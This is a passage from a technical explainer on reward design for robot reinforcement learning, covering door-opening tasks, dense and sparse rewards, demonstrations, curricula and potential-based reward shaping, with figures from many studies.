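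The real robot opened a push door more than 15 times in a row without failing. Its movements were highly dynamic, and Schwarke and colleagues advise anyone who wants gentler motion to choose a task reward that doesn't favour finishing quickly. Theirs gives a reward for every step the door is open, which favours speed, as the Door Close reward does.

### Starting closer to success

The latched door is hard to open by chance because the robot has to get four unlikely steps right in the same episode. Suppose some episodes begin with the hand already holding a turned handle. The robot then only has to pull, which it does by chance in 1 of 10 episodes. Once it pulls reliably, it can start by gripping an unturned handle, which it turns by chance about once in 50 episodes. Adding the two earlier steps in the same way brings the total wait to about 10 + 50 + 20 + 10 = 90 episodes, rather than 100,000,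 because the waiting times add up instead of multiplying. The robot also needs practice to make each step reliable.

Yin and colleagues use this idea without the fixed order. Their program generates four kinds of starting position and mixes them at random: the gripper somewhere in the workspace with the object on the table, the gripper close to the object, the object in a firm grasp in mid-air, and the object at or near its goal. The method needs no demonstrations. The designer specifies the object, its possible goal positions and the area in which the robot may work. Robots trained this way learned long tasks such as picking up a table leg and screwing it into place.

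Their reward function rewards success, but it also has general terms for bringing the gripper to the object and the object to its goal, so it isn't purely sparse. These terms have the same weights for every task. The starting positions don't tie the robot to a particular method either. In a task that involved putting a drawer into a cabinet, the trained robot flipped the drawer over and pushed it in without grasping it firmly, although the starting positions included firm grasps.

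This approach only works if the designer can place the robot and the object anywhere. That is easy in a simulator, but on a real door someone would have to keep resetting the handle. Starting close to the goal also isn't always enough. Schwarke and colleagues started their robot beside the door, in some cases with a wheel already touching the handle, and gradually moved the start further away. The robot didn't learn to open the door, though they believe a more intricate schedule would have worked.

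### Starting from demonstrations

Many recent projects use reinforcement learning with a sparse reward to train a policy that already succeeds some of the time. A person first demonstrates the task, usually by steering the robot remotely, and the policy learns to imitate the demonstrations.

Li and colleagues did this with a version of the vision-language-action model OpenVLA-OFT. One of their tests was LIBERO-Long, a set of ten longer manipulation tasks in simulation. After imitating one demonstration per task, the model succeeded in 17.3 per cent of attempts. It then practised extensively in simulation through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and its success rate rose to 91.7 per cent. That was higher than the 86.5 per cent achieved by imitating all 50 demonstrations per task without reinforcement learning. Using both the 50 demonstrations and reinforcement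 learning gave 98.5 per cent.

Without that single demonstration, the model solved none of the LIBERO tasks, and Li and colleagues write that it could not learn them by trial and error. To test this dependence, they varied the number of demonstrations given before reinforcement learning on five tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots.

| Demonstrations per task | Five-task average, before → after | Picking up two bottles, before → after |
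|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 7.3% → 25.4% | 1.2% → 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 28.2% → 50.4% | 29.7% → 68.3% |

With no demonstrations, the model never succeeded at any of the five tasks, even though it had already trained on a large collection of robot data. Every attempt therefore got the same reward.

The bottle task shows why a very low success rate is nearly as bad as never succeeding. The training program discards any group of eight attempts in which all succeed or all fail, because the model can't learn from such a group. If each attempt has a 1.2 per cent chance of success, the program keeps only about 9 per cent of groups. If the chance is 29.7 per cent, it keeps about 94 per cent. The real proportions would be somewhat different, because the program makes the model act more randomly in training than in testing.

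The starting success rate only partly determines the final one. With 100 demonstrations, the model began at about 10 per cent both for moving a can next to a pot and for placing a phone on a stand. Training raised the rate to 51.6 per cent with the can but only 18.8 per cent with the phone. The robot can also learn a different method from the one demonstrated. Some trained policies pushed objects that the demonstrations had shown them how to grasp.

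Policies that learn in simulation with a success-only reward can also work on real robots. Li and colleagues raised the average success rate on four real tasks from 17.5 to 38.5 per cent without collecting any real demonstrations. In *VTLA-RL*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that uses touch sensors and cameras to pick up containers of unknown weight. They started from π0.5, another vision-language-action model, and gave it 30 real and 30 simulated demonstrations per task. During reinforcement learning in simulation, the reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

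In simulated tests with the heaviest drinks can, their policy succeeded in 96 per cent of attempts, while two comparison policies, labelled Gentle and Firm, succeeded in 32 and 18 per cent. Nobody had to write a formula for how hard to grip at each weight, which illustrates the freedom that Sutton and Barto's advice leaves to the robot. But the success test did not include contact force, so a robot that squeezed a container harder than necessary would have received the same reward.

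Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, also found that the robot needs to learn from demonstrations before it starts practising. Their models first imitate a mixture of real and simulated demonstrations, then practise in simulation while continuing to imitate the real ones. When the researchers started the model π0.5 at the second stage, its success rate in simulation was still close to zero after several million steps.

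Shi and colleagues gave their two models different rewards for picking up an object and placing it in a bowl. OpenVLA, the weaker model on this task, received a dense reward, and π0.5 received one they call sparse. Even the sparse reward gave 0.2 for a successful grasp, before the 1 for placing the object, and it subtracted 0.4 if the object later left the bowl. For the other three tasks, which were pushing a cube, opening a drawer and closing a drawer, they describe only dense rewards.

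On the real robot, reinforcement learning raised OpenVLA's success rate at picking and placing from 23.4 to 57.8 per cent, and π0.5's from 68.8 to 81.3 per cent. Since each model had its own reward, these figures don't show which reward works better. But the choice of reward for each model fits the pattern in Li and colleagues' results. A policy that rarely succeeds has more to gain from a reward for getting closer to completing the task than one that already succeeds often and can learn mainly from its successes.

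## Guide the robot step by step: how dense rewards are built and what they cost

A dense reward gives the robot feedback long before its first success. It gives a little reward when the hand nears the handle, more when the handle turns, and more again when the door moves. Robots have learned to open real, latched doors by practising in simulation with long, elaborate reward functions of this kind.

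### Two robots that open doors

In *Learning to Open and Traverse Doors with a Legged Manipulator*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot with a hook at the end of its arm, to turn a door handle, open the door and walk through, without telling it whether to push or pull.

Their reward has two stages. While the robot is opening the door, it earns at each step

opening reward = 3 × door score + handle score

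The door score rises from 0 for a shut door to 1 for a door that is 75 degrees open. The handle score gives up to 1 point for how close the hook is to the handle, up to 1 for the hook's orientation, up to 1 for how far the handle has turned, and 0.5 while the handle is inside the hook. The robot loses 1 point if the handle slips out of the hook. Once the door is 30 degrees open, the robot gets the full 3.5 points for the handle whatever the hook does, because it no longer needs the handle. At a pull door, it can then earn up to 2 more points for moving its body and hook around the open panel. Further terms penalise collisions, a tilted body and an overstretched arm.

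When a push door passes 70 degrees, the second stage begins, and the robot earns up to 1 point a step for walking towards and through the doorway. Just short of 70 degrees, the robot can collect about 6.3 points a step. If the walking reward had replaced those points, the robot would have scored highest by holding the door at 69 degrees until time ran out. Zhang and colleagues note that a policy can fail to move on to the next stage, so their robot keeps receiving the maximum opening reward throughout the second stage.

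Zhang and colleagues also had to block other side effects. Without a cap on the walking reward, the policy could learn to throw the robot's arm around to move the body faster than intended. When the simulated handle had ordinary friction, the policy tended to turn it with the momentum of a swinging hook. They dealt with that by making the handle frictionless in the simulator instead of changing the reward.

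The robot got through a real spring-loaded door in 38 of 40 trials: all 20 from the pull side and 18 of 20 from the push side. It opened the door every time, but twice got caught on the side of the door frame, which stuck out in a way the simulated frames did not. All 40 trials used the same door, with a motion capture system to track its position.

DoorMan is a policy that controls a humanoid robot using ordinary camera images. Xue, He and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, split the task into six stages, from walking up to the door to passing through it, and wrote a reward with 33 weighted terms. Thirteen of the terms are penalties that apply at every stage, including some for touching the door panel or its frame. The weights range from 0.00001 for joint acceleration to 1,000 for a terminated episode. DoorMan succeeded in 83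 per cent of real-world attempts, compared with 80 per cent for experts who steered the same robot with a virtual-reality headset and 60 per cent for people with less than a day's practice. It was about a quarter faster than the experts.

The 33 terms alone did not get the robot through the task. At first it grasped the handle clumsily, which incurred penalties for effort and contact force and sometimes made it fall. It then "unlearned" grasping and kept away from the handle. Xue and colleagues solved this by saving snapshots of the simulation whenever the robot entered a new stage, and starting some later episodes from them. With the same reward and 100 snapshots per stage, the robot reached all the stages within about 1,700 rounds of training. With 10 it needed more than 4,000, and with none it never got past the grasp.

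Xue and colleagues also used the dense reward only in the first stage of training, to train a policy that could read the door's exact position from the simulator. A second policy learned to imitate the first from images and succeeded in 50 to 70 per cent of simulated attempts. That was often enough for it to learn from a sparse reward, and further training with a reward that was mainly a yes-or-no signal for success raised its rate to between 81 and 86 per cent.

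### One door formula, term by term

A shorter reward makes it easier to see what each part does. Sharma, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Compose Hierarchical Object-Centric Controllers for Robotic Manipulation*, trained a Franka arm to turn a door handle and pull the door open by 35 degrees. As they describe it in words, the reward at each step is

reward = 10 × (how much closer the hand has come to the handle)
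+ 10 × (how much nearer the handle is to its target angle)
+ 100 × (how much nearer the door is to its target angle)
− 0.01 − 0.001 × (contact force)
+ 100, if the task is complete

The paper's equation doesn't quite match this description. It subtracts the old distances from the new ones, which would reward the hand for moving away from the handle. Its door term mixes the handle's angle with the door's, and its bonus depends on the handle's angle. These are probably misprints, since the robots the group trained did open doors.

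The first three terms measure the change since the previous step. The Door Close formula instead rewards the positions of the hand and door at every step, so an arm can accumulate reward by hovering. Under the Franka formula, a hand that stays at the handle gets no further reward, and a hand that moves away and comes back gets no net reward, apart from a small effect of discounting.

The table shows the reward a successful attempt might earn, assuming the formula uses metres, radians and newtons, the hand starts 50 centimetres from the handle, and the robot gets the bonus once. The times and the force are made up.

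| Part of the attempt | Points |
|---|---|
| Bring the hand to the handle | +5 |
| Turn the handle 90 degrees | +15.7 |
| Open the door 35 degrees | +61.1 |
| Take 300 steps | −3 |
| Pull with 50 newtons for 100 of those steps | −5 |
| Complete the task | +100 |

Each weight can be too small or too large. If the approach weight is too small, the hand has to find the handle by chance, which brings back the exploration problem. If it is 10,000 instead of 10, the hand's shaking obscures the reward for opening the door, because a 1-millimetre tremor changes the reward by 10 points, while opening the door by one degree earns only 1.7.

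With too little reward for turning the handle, a robot that has grasped it has no reason to turn it, and may never discover that the door can move. Too much reward discourages the robot from letting go later, because a spring then returns the handle to its resting position and the robot loses everything it earned for turning it. At a weight of 10 it loses 15.7 points. At 100 it loses 157, more than the bonus, so it would do best to keep holding the handle down. That does no harm in this task, which ends with the door partly open, but a robot that has to walk through needs to let go. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by holding the handle score constant once the door is 30 degrees open. Xue and colleagues reverse the term, so that their robot earns points for releasing the handle in the last two stages.

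If the reward gives too little weight to moving the door, the penalties for time and force outweigh the reward for pulling, and a robot that has never reached the bonus may stop after turning the handle. If the weight is too large, the robot benefits from moving the door in any way that works. Sharma and colleagues ruled out the crudest ways by keeping the simulated door shut until the handle has turned far enough, "to avoid trivial policy solutions".

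The penalty of 0.01 per step discourages the robot from wasting time. A much larger penalty would make it rush, and if an episode can also end in failure, a quick failure can earn a higher total reward than a slow success.

The force penalty is the term most relevant to a slammed door, but at this weight it is tiny. A blow of 500 newtons that lasts one step subtracts half a point. A steady 50-newton pull over 100 steps subtracts 5 points, ten times as much, because the penalty adds up force over time without penalizing peaks more heavily. Raising the weight to 0.1 would make the robot lose 50 points for the blow but 500 for the gentle pull. That is far more than the total reward available for the task, so the robot would score highest by not touching the door. A designer who wants to discourage blows without discouraging contact needs a different kind of term, such as a penalty only on forces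 above a limit.

The bonus makes finishing worthwhile, but the larger it is, the less the other terms matter. A bonus of 100 points offsets the penalty for 2,000 steps of pulling with 50 newtons. If the bonus were 100,000 points, the penalty for using force would be negligible, and training would depend mostly on how often the robot succeeded by chance, as with a sparse reward.

The same reward formula gave different results depending on what actions the policy could choose. In their main method, Sharma and colleagues let the policy combine up to three ready-made movements at a time, such as moving towards the handle, lining up the gripper with it, or pulling with a force of 50 newtons. These policies opened the training doors in more than 98 per cent of simulated attempts, and a real arm opened its door in all 10 trials. When the policy controlled the hand's position and angle directly,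 it succeeded in 0.2 per cent of attempts. It reached the handle but did not learn to turn it and pull the door open. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of the task, not to a lack of information in the reward. A dense reward scores some results higher than others, but the robot still has to find the movements that produce them by trial and error.

### A month of work on one reward

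A dense reward can take a lot of work to design. In *DrS*, Mu, Liu and Su (2024) examined the reward for opening a cabinet door in ManiSkill2, the second edition of the ManiSkill benchmark. The reward has more than 100 lines of code, 10 candidate terms and over 20 numbers to tune. ManiSkill's developers told them that it took more than a month to write. Most of that time went into trying out terms and adjusting their numbers.

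Some choices in the code would be hard to guess from the task. Until the door is open far enough, the robot can earn up to 1.5 points a step for how fast the door opens, but only 0.5 for how far open it is. After that, it loses points for the door's speed. To avoid penalizing the robot for succeeding, the code adds the full 1.5 points back once the door is open, much as Zhang and colleagues keep rewarding the robot for the opened door. In a comment left in the code, a programmer asks whether the lower limit used for the door's angle is "problematic".

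Mu and colleagues propose a cheaper method, in which the designer writes only yes-or-no tests for the stages of the task. For the cabinet door there are three:

- whether both fingers are touching the handle with some force
- whether the door has opened to 90 per cent of its range
- whether the door is still

The last two already belong to the benchmark's success test. The designer's code shrinks to seven lines with one number to tune.

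A reward that simply paid the number of the current stage would still leave long stretches without any signal. The method fills them in by training a small neural network for each stage, called a discriminator. The discriminator for stage k sees situations from attempts that got beyond that stage and from attempts that did not, and learns to tell them apart. Its output becomes part of the reward:

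reward = k + ⅓ × tanh(output of the discriminator for stage k)

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so the reward lies between about 0.67 and 1.33 in stage 1 and between about 1.67 and 2.33 in stage 2. A robot always earns more per step in a later stage than in an earlier one, and within a stage it earns more in situations that tend to lead to the next stage.

Mu and colleagues trained these rewards on one set of objects and then used them to train new robots on different objects. For picking up objects and turning taps, the learned rewards worked about as well as the hand-written ones. For cabinet doors, the learned rewards were trained on four doors and tested on six others. They did worse than the hand-written formula that took a month, but better than a reward that gave only the stage number. Besides the seven lines of code, the method used demonstrations, 200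 of them for the cabinet doors, from a robot that had already learned the task by reinforcement learning.

The exact tests did not matter much. In the pick-up task, the robot learned about equally well whether the test for reaching the goal allowed an error of 2.5, 5 or 10 centimetres. The number of stages mattered more. The robots learned more slowly with two stages than with three, and with only one, the learned reward failed to train new robots.

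The researchers left out cabinets with a single door. A robot can open those by kicking the side of the door, and it readily learns to do so from a sparse reward. This supports the earlier estimate that a robot moving at random would open a door by hitting it long before it opened one by grasping it. Because of this exclusion, their results cover only doors that the robot could not kick open.

### Measuring the reward on a real robot

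On a real robot, sensors or a vision system must supply every quantity in the reward. The arm's joint readings give the position of its hand, but the Franka formula also needs the angles of the handle and door, and the contact force.

Ibarz and colleagues report that real robot arms can learn simple tasks such as opening a door in 2 to 4 hours of practice, if they receive a few direct measurements instead of images. A policy that learns from images doesn't need those measurements as input, but they are still needed to calculate its reward. Building a vision system by hand to supply them partly defeats the purpose of learning from images.

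Both door robots avoided the problem by doing their reinforcement learning in simulation. A trained robot still needs its observations, but it no longer needs its reward. ANYmal needed the positions of the handle and doorway, which Zhang and colleagues measured with motion capture cameras or printed markers. It had no sensor for the handle's angle, although it had been rewarded in training for turning the handle. The missing sensor led to a common failure in which the robot didn't turn the handle far enough, acted as if the door were unlatched, and moved back and forth as it tried pushing and pulling.

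### Two sets of rewards for the same tasks

Meta-World has two sets of dense rewards for the same tasks, which allows a rare direct comparison. McLean and colleagues describe how both came about.

The first set of rewards began with one for picking up an object and carrying it over a wall. It guided the arm through a fixed sequence: open the gripper above the object, lower it, close it, lift the object clear of any wall, move it above the goal and lower it. The designers adapted this reward to other tasks by removing the steps that seemed unnecessary. This worked reasonably well for some tasks, but for others, maximising the reward never produced a policy with a high success rate. In those cases the formula itself was at fault, since better training would only have produced more of the wrong behaviour.

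For the second set, the designers wrote mostly separate rewards for the 50 tasks, with four aims:

1. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that builds on the same principle as REINFORCE, should reach a high success rate within 20 million time steps.
2. The rewards should be "minimally opinionated", so that the robot makes no movements that obviously come from the reward and not from the success test.
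3. The rewards should be of similar size across tasks.
4. Each reward should depend only on the present situation, with no memory of earlier steps.

They found the first three hard to achieve together but came fairly close. PPO succeeded roughly 90 per cent of the time on at least 45 of the 50 tasks.

The new rewards consist of scores between 0 and 1 for conditions such as "the hand is near the object". To require two conditions at once, the designers combine their scores a and b with a formula called the Hamacher product:

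a and b together = ab / (a + b − ab)

If one score is 0.9 and the other 0.1, the combined score is only about 0.1, so the robot can't make up for failing one condition by doing well on the other. Tasks where either condition should count by itself, such as Door Close, use a weighted sum instead.

When PPO did poorly on a task, the designers added conditions to the reward until PPO did well enough. They judged this by the success rate, so they would have corrected a reward that left doors open, but not one that led the robot to slam them. Requiring the robot to grasp the handle would also have made the reward more opinionated than they wanted, since the success test for Door Close checks only where the handle ends up. The missing grasp term therefore fits their aims, whether or not they thought about slamming.

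McLean and colleagues tested how much the choice of reward affects the results. They trained several algorithms with each set of rewards to perform ten tasks using a single policy, and repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives the average success rates in per cent for three algorithms, which differ in how their networks share information between tasks.

| Algorithm | Version 1 rewards | Version 2 rewards |
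|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 61.4 | 83.2 |

PaCo looks nearly useless with one set of rewards and respectable with the other, although the robot, the tasks and the success tests are the same. The choice of reward can also change which algorithm seems best. An earlier publication compared Soft Modularization's results from the first set with MOORE's from the second, and MOORE scored much higher. When both use the second set, Soft Modularization scores slightly higher.

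Much of the difference seems to come from the size of the rewards. These algorithms estimate future returns with a neural network, and the estimates were much less accurate with the first set, whose rewards vary widely from task to task. Even multiplying every reward by the same positive number can affect learning, although in theory it doesn't change which behaviour is best. The second set's designers found that PPO learned significantly better when the highest reward per step was 10 than when it was 1.

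### When the penalties crowd out the task

DoorMan's robot gave up grasping because it met the penalties for bad contact before it had learned to profit from good contact. Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, studied this problem in general. They divide the reward into two parts:

reward = task reward + w × side reward

The task reward covers reaching the goal and making progress towards it. The side reward, weighted by w, covers how the robot should behave on the way, such as moving smoothly. A robot can often do well on the side reward by barely moving, and training may then get stuck on that behavior.

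Their remedy is a two-stage curriculum. The robot first trains on the task reward alone. Once its estimated return has stayed above a set threshold for some time, the program switches to the full reward. The program stores both rewards for every step, so the robot can still learn from its earlier attempts after the switch.

They tried this on 15 simulated control tasks, with a penalty for large actions as the side reward. With the penalty weighted at 1, robots that trained on the full reward from the start failed to learn some of the tasks, including making a two-legged figure run. Most of their reward came from avoiding the penalty. With the curriculum, robots did at least as well at the task itself in nearly every case. The curriculum made little difference where small actions helped with the task anyway, as in balancing a pole, and none where the robot couldn't learn the task even without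 a penalty.

A second test used a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The robot earned 100 points for arriving and up to 1 point per step for each of three side terms, which covered its speed, smoothness and distance from a planned path. With the side terms at a weight of 1, it could earn more from them in 34 steps than from reaching the goal. Robots trained with the curriculum reached the goal more often at every weight tested, and one version kept a high success rate even at the largest weight.

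To find out why the curriculum helped, Freitag and colleagues erased either the network's settings or the stored attempts at the switch. Erasing the settings removed much of the benefit, while erasing the attempts made little difference. The robot apparently benefits from already knowing how to do the task when the penalties begin. The evidence comes only from simulation, with four training runs per experiment, and some robots got worse at the task after the switch. An earlier project found its three-stage curriculum largely ineffective.

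A curriculum of this kind changes when each reward term is introduced, but not the final formula. It suits cases where completing the task properly would earn the most reward, but training gets stuck before the robot discovers this. It could make matters worse for a door that a blow can shut. In the first stage, when only the door's position is rewarded, the robot would probably learn to slam it. Slamming would already be a habit when the force penalty was added, and the robot would have to discover a gentler method that earned more.

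## When added rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged

A shaping reward can fail even when it rewards only useful steps. Suppose a robot gets 1 point each time its hand arrives at the door handle and 1 point when the door shuts, which ends the episode. Taking the handle and closing the door earns 2 points, but touching the handle, backing away and returning every 10 steps earns about 50 points in a 500-step episode and leaves the door open. Discounting reduces the difference, but going back and forth still scores higher. With a discount factor of 0.99, it returns about 9.4, compared with about 1.35 for closing the door at step 80.

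Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. If the goal is far away, a lap with a radius of 30 metres brings the bicycle about 60 metres closer, which earned a reward, and then takes it 60 metres back, which carried no penalty.

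A lecture by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a numerical example of the problem. The bicycle loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. The designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction, so a move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1. Moving forward and then back therefore earns 1 point in total. Without discounting or a time limit, the bicycle can always earn more by repeating this before it reaches the goal.

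The same mistake still ruins training with modern algorithms. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a small grid through a single gap in either a wall or a strip of deadly lava. One version of the reward gave agents a bonus for getting closer to the goal but no penalty for moving away. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task, and almost all of their test episodes contained loops. Stepping back and forth between two squares earned about as much discounted reward as reaching the goal.

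### A bonus that the robot has to pay back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that removes the incentive to loop. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to success. At each step, the robot receives its ordinary reward, here called the base reward, plus

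F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the action, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor. The robot gains points when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses them when it moves back. According to their theorem, the policies that are best with this added reward are exactly those that are best without it, whatever potential the designer chooses.

To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over three steps:

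first step: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

second step: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

third step: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Each positive term cancels the negative term on the next line, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Over an episode of T steps, the sum is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the last state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true if the episode never ends and the potentials stay within fixed limits, because γᵀ shrinks towards zero. The robot can't change where it started, so the bonus changes every policy's return from that start by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

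The theorem has a converse, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states with its conditions. Among bonuses that depend only on the state before an action, the action itself and the state after it, no other form preserves the best policies for every environment and base reward, apart from a simple rescaling of the reward. A different bonus may be harmless for a particular door, but the designer has to know enough about that door to check.

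The Franka arm's reward for approaching the handle nearly has this form already, but it leaves out the factor γ.

### The handle loop with numbers

Suppose the potential is 1 when the hand is at the handle and 0 everywhere else, and γ is 0.99. The robot gets 0.99 for arriving at the handle and loses 1 for leaving it. If it leaves on the next step, discounting reduces that loss to 0.99, so the added rewards sum to zero. If it stays longer before leaving, it also loses 0.01 at each step it stays, but the discounted total is still exactly zero.

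The table shows the discounted return of four behaviours. The base reward is 1 when the door shuts, which ends the episode. The columns differ only in how the hand is rewarded for reaching the handle.

| Behaviour | 1 for every arrival | 1 for the first arrival only | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slam the door at step 20 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Touch the handle at step 10, slam at step 30 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 0.74 |
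| Take the handle at step 10, close at step 80 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.45 |
| Touch the handle every 10 steps, never close the door | 9.4 | 0.90 | 0 |

Rewarding only the first arrival is a common fix, and it stops the loop. But *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which behaviour earns the most. In the door task, the bonus makes a careful close earn more than a plain slam, as the designer would want, but tapping the handle and then slamming the door earns more than either.

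The potential-based bonus removes both problems. Its column is the same as for the base reward alone, so the plain slam scores highest again. Under both this base reward and the Door Close reward, the best behaviour is to shut the door as soon as possible. By the theorem, a potential-based bonus for grasping can't change this, however large it is. To make the careful close the best behaviour, the designer has to change the base reward, for example by adding a penalty for hard contact.

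A potential-based bonus could still help when the base reward gives a slam and a careful close the same return, as an undiscounted sparse reward does. A potential that rises as the hand grasps the handle leaves the two tied, but it might lead the robot to discover the careful close first.

### What happens at the end of an episode

The cancellation leaves one term that depends on the robot's behaviour: γᵀΦ(s_T), the discounted potential of the last state. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which adds a progress reward of this form for robot manipulation, proves the guarantee for episodes that never end, where this term vanishes. Real training episodes stop when the robot succeeds, fails or runs out of time.

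*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that shaping can change the best policy when the states that end an episode have nonzero potentials. In its example, the robot can end the episode in one of two states. The first has a base reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a base reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ at 0.99 and a starting potential of 0, the first earns 990 after shaping and the second about 110, so the best policy is now to end in the first state, even though its base reward is lower.

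An arm could do something similar by holding the handle of an open door until time runs out. Without discounting, it would keep the full point for being at the handle, which is as much as it would get for slamming the door. With a discount factor of 0.99 over 500 steps, it would keep less than 0.01 of a point.

Grześ solves this by treating the potential as zero in whatever state the episode ends, so the arm at the handle loses its point on the last step. Leaving out the bonus on that step isn't enough, because the robot keeps the credit it has already built up. *AtomicRL* (2026), which trains robots on long manipulation tasks, leaves out the final bonus, even when the episode ends because time ran out. Its robots can therefore keep some reward for unfinished progress, although *AtomicRL* gradually lowers the weight of the bonus during training.

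### Learning speed

Even when the reward makes the intended behaviour optimal, a robot may take too long to learn it. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) examines how a potential-based reward affects Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of the return it expects from each action in each state. Adding this reward has the same effect on the algorithm's behaviour as adding the potential Φ(s) to the table's starting values and leaving the original reward unchanged.

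So the potential is a first guess at how promising each state is. A perfect guess would be the return the best policy can get from that state, but a designer who knew this would already have solved most of the problem. A bad guess can slow the robot's learning. Wiewiora warns that if the starting values are too low, the time needed to reach the goal even once can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

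Khabibullaev and Dandekar showed how much the choice of potential matters by comparing, on a grid, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal with one based on the shortest path around the barrier. Their agents saw only a nearby area of 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 squares. The table gives the success rate after training, in per cent, averaged over ten runs per entry.

| Added reward | Wall, 7×7 view | Lava, 7×7 view | Wall, 5×5 view | Lava, 5×5 view |
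|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 76 | 96 | 71 |
| Straight-line potential | 97 | 61 | 93 | 71 |
| Shortest-path potential | 98 | 93 | 68 | 89 |
| Bonus for approaching, no penalty for retreating | 0 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

The shortest-path potential helped with the lava, where agents without a bonus usually failed because they couldn't find the gap. This potential leads agents through the gap, while the straight-line potential often points them into the lava. With the wall, agents already did well without a bonus, and the straight-line potential slowed them down when they had the smaller view.

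The potentials also made early training more dangerous. Both were negative everywhere except at the end of an episode, where they had to be zero. Under the straight-line potential, an agent halfway to the goal got a bonus of about 0.5 for falling into the lava, which ends the episode, and at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. These bonuses cancel over a whole episode, so falling in is never the best policy, but an untrained agent hasn't learned that. With the larger view, 53 per cent of early training episodes ended in the lava under the straight-line potential, compared with 23 per cent without a bonus. For a real robot, the equivalent would be more damage during training, even if the finished policy were safe.

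The low figure of 68 per cent comes from three runs that got stuck in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected the discount factor, which had the side effect of giving agents a tiny bonus for standing still. They shifted the potential so that standing still brought a small penalty instead, but two of ten runs still failed, and they don't know why. Training can evidently still end in a loop, even though the theorem rules out loops as the best policy.

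According to *Beyond Pixels* (2026), training with a potential-based reward can be unstable in manipulation tasks because a robot that drops an object at the last moment is very close to success just before it fails. To address this, the paper adds a second potential that rises with each milestone the robot reaches.

### A test on a running humanoid

Most early tests of potential-based rewards used grids or simple machines. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tried them on a simulated version of the MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot. It had to run and turn at commanded speeds by controlling ten leg joints. They compared three rewards, with ten training runs each:

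- a baseline that rewarded the robot for matching the commanded speeds and penalised falls, jerky movements and excessive effort
- the baseline plus direct rewards at every step for an upright body, a body height near 0.6 metres, and straight, symmetrical legs
- the baseline plus the same three terms as potentials, so that the robot earned points for improving its posture and not for maintaining it

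All three rewards produced robots that ran about equally well. Robots trained with the potential-based reward learned only slightly faster and ended with only a slightly higher baseline reward. Their results varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for the direct rewards and 2.025 for the baseline.

The main advantage of the potential-based terms was that their weights were easier to choose. Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each posture term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, and the potential-based terms worked consistently across most of this range. With large direct rewards, the robot prioritised posture and ran worse, especially when the reward was for staying upright, because a runner's body naturally leans and sways. Even at the tuned weights, the robot trained with direct rewards kept its body at an average height of 0.596 metres, close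 to the designers' target, while the one trained with potential-based rewards averaged 0.639 metres.

The baseline robots often ran with their legs turned inward, and they tended to fall in fast turns. Jeon and colleagues think this posture helped the robots stay up early in training and then persisted. Both kinds of shaping corrected it. The potential-based robots also earned slightly more baseline reward, so the inward-turned posture probably wasn't the best policy, and correcting it doesn't contradict the theorem. A potential can help a robot unlearn a bad behaviour if the base reward already favours a better one, but the base reward in the door task doesn't favour anything better than slamming.

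Jeon and colleagues changed the theorem's formula in their experiment. Training was unstable with the proper discount factor in the bonus, so they set γ to 1 there and kept 0.99 for the rest of the algorithm. They acknowledge that this technically gives up the guarantee. The change means that a robot holding a perfect posture loses none of its potential, instead of 1 per cent at every step.

They recommend the potential form for robotics because any direct reward that depends only on the robot's state is easy to convert to it. If the hand term in the Door Close reward were converted, an arm that hovered beside an open door would receive about 3 points once, instead of at every step.

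### Treating means as ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, place reward loops within a more general mistake. People want some things for their own sake and others because they lead to something else. A state's reward is what it is worth in itself, while its value is the reward it can be expected to lead to. A hand on the handle has a high value if a shut door usually follows, but it may have no reward of its own. Marklund and colleagues study proxy rewards that mix the two:

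proxy reward = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

The parameter β, between 0 and 1, measures how far the proxy treats means as ends. In a simple environment with three states, even a small β can provably make the worst possible behaviour score highest under the proxy.

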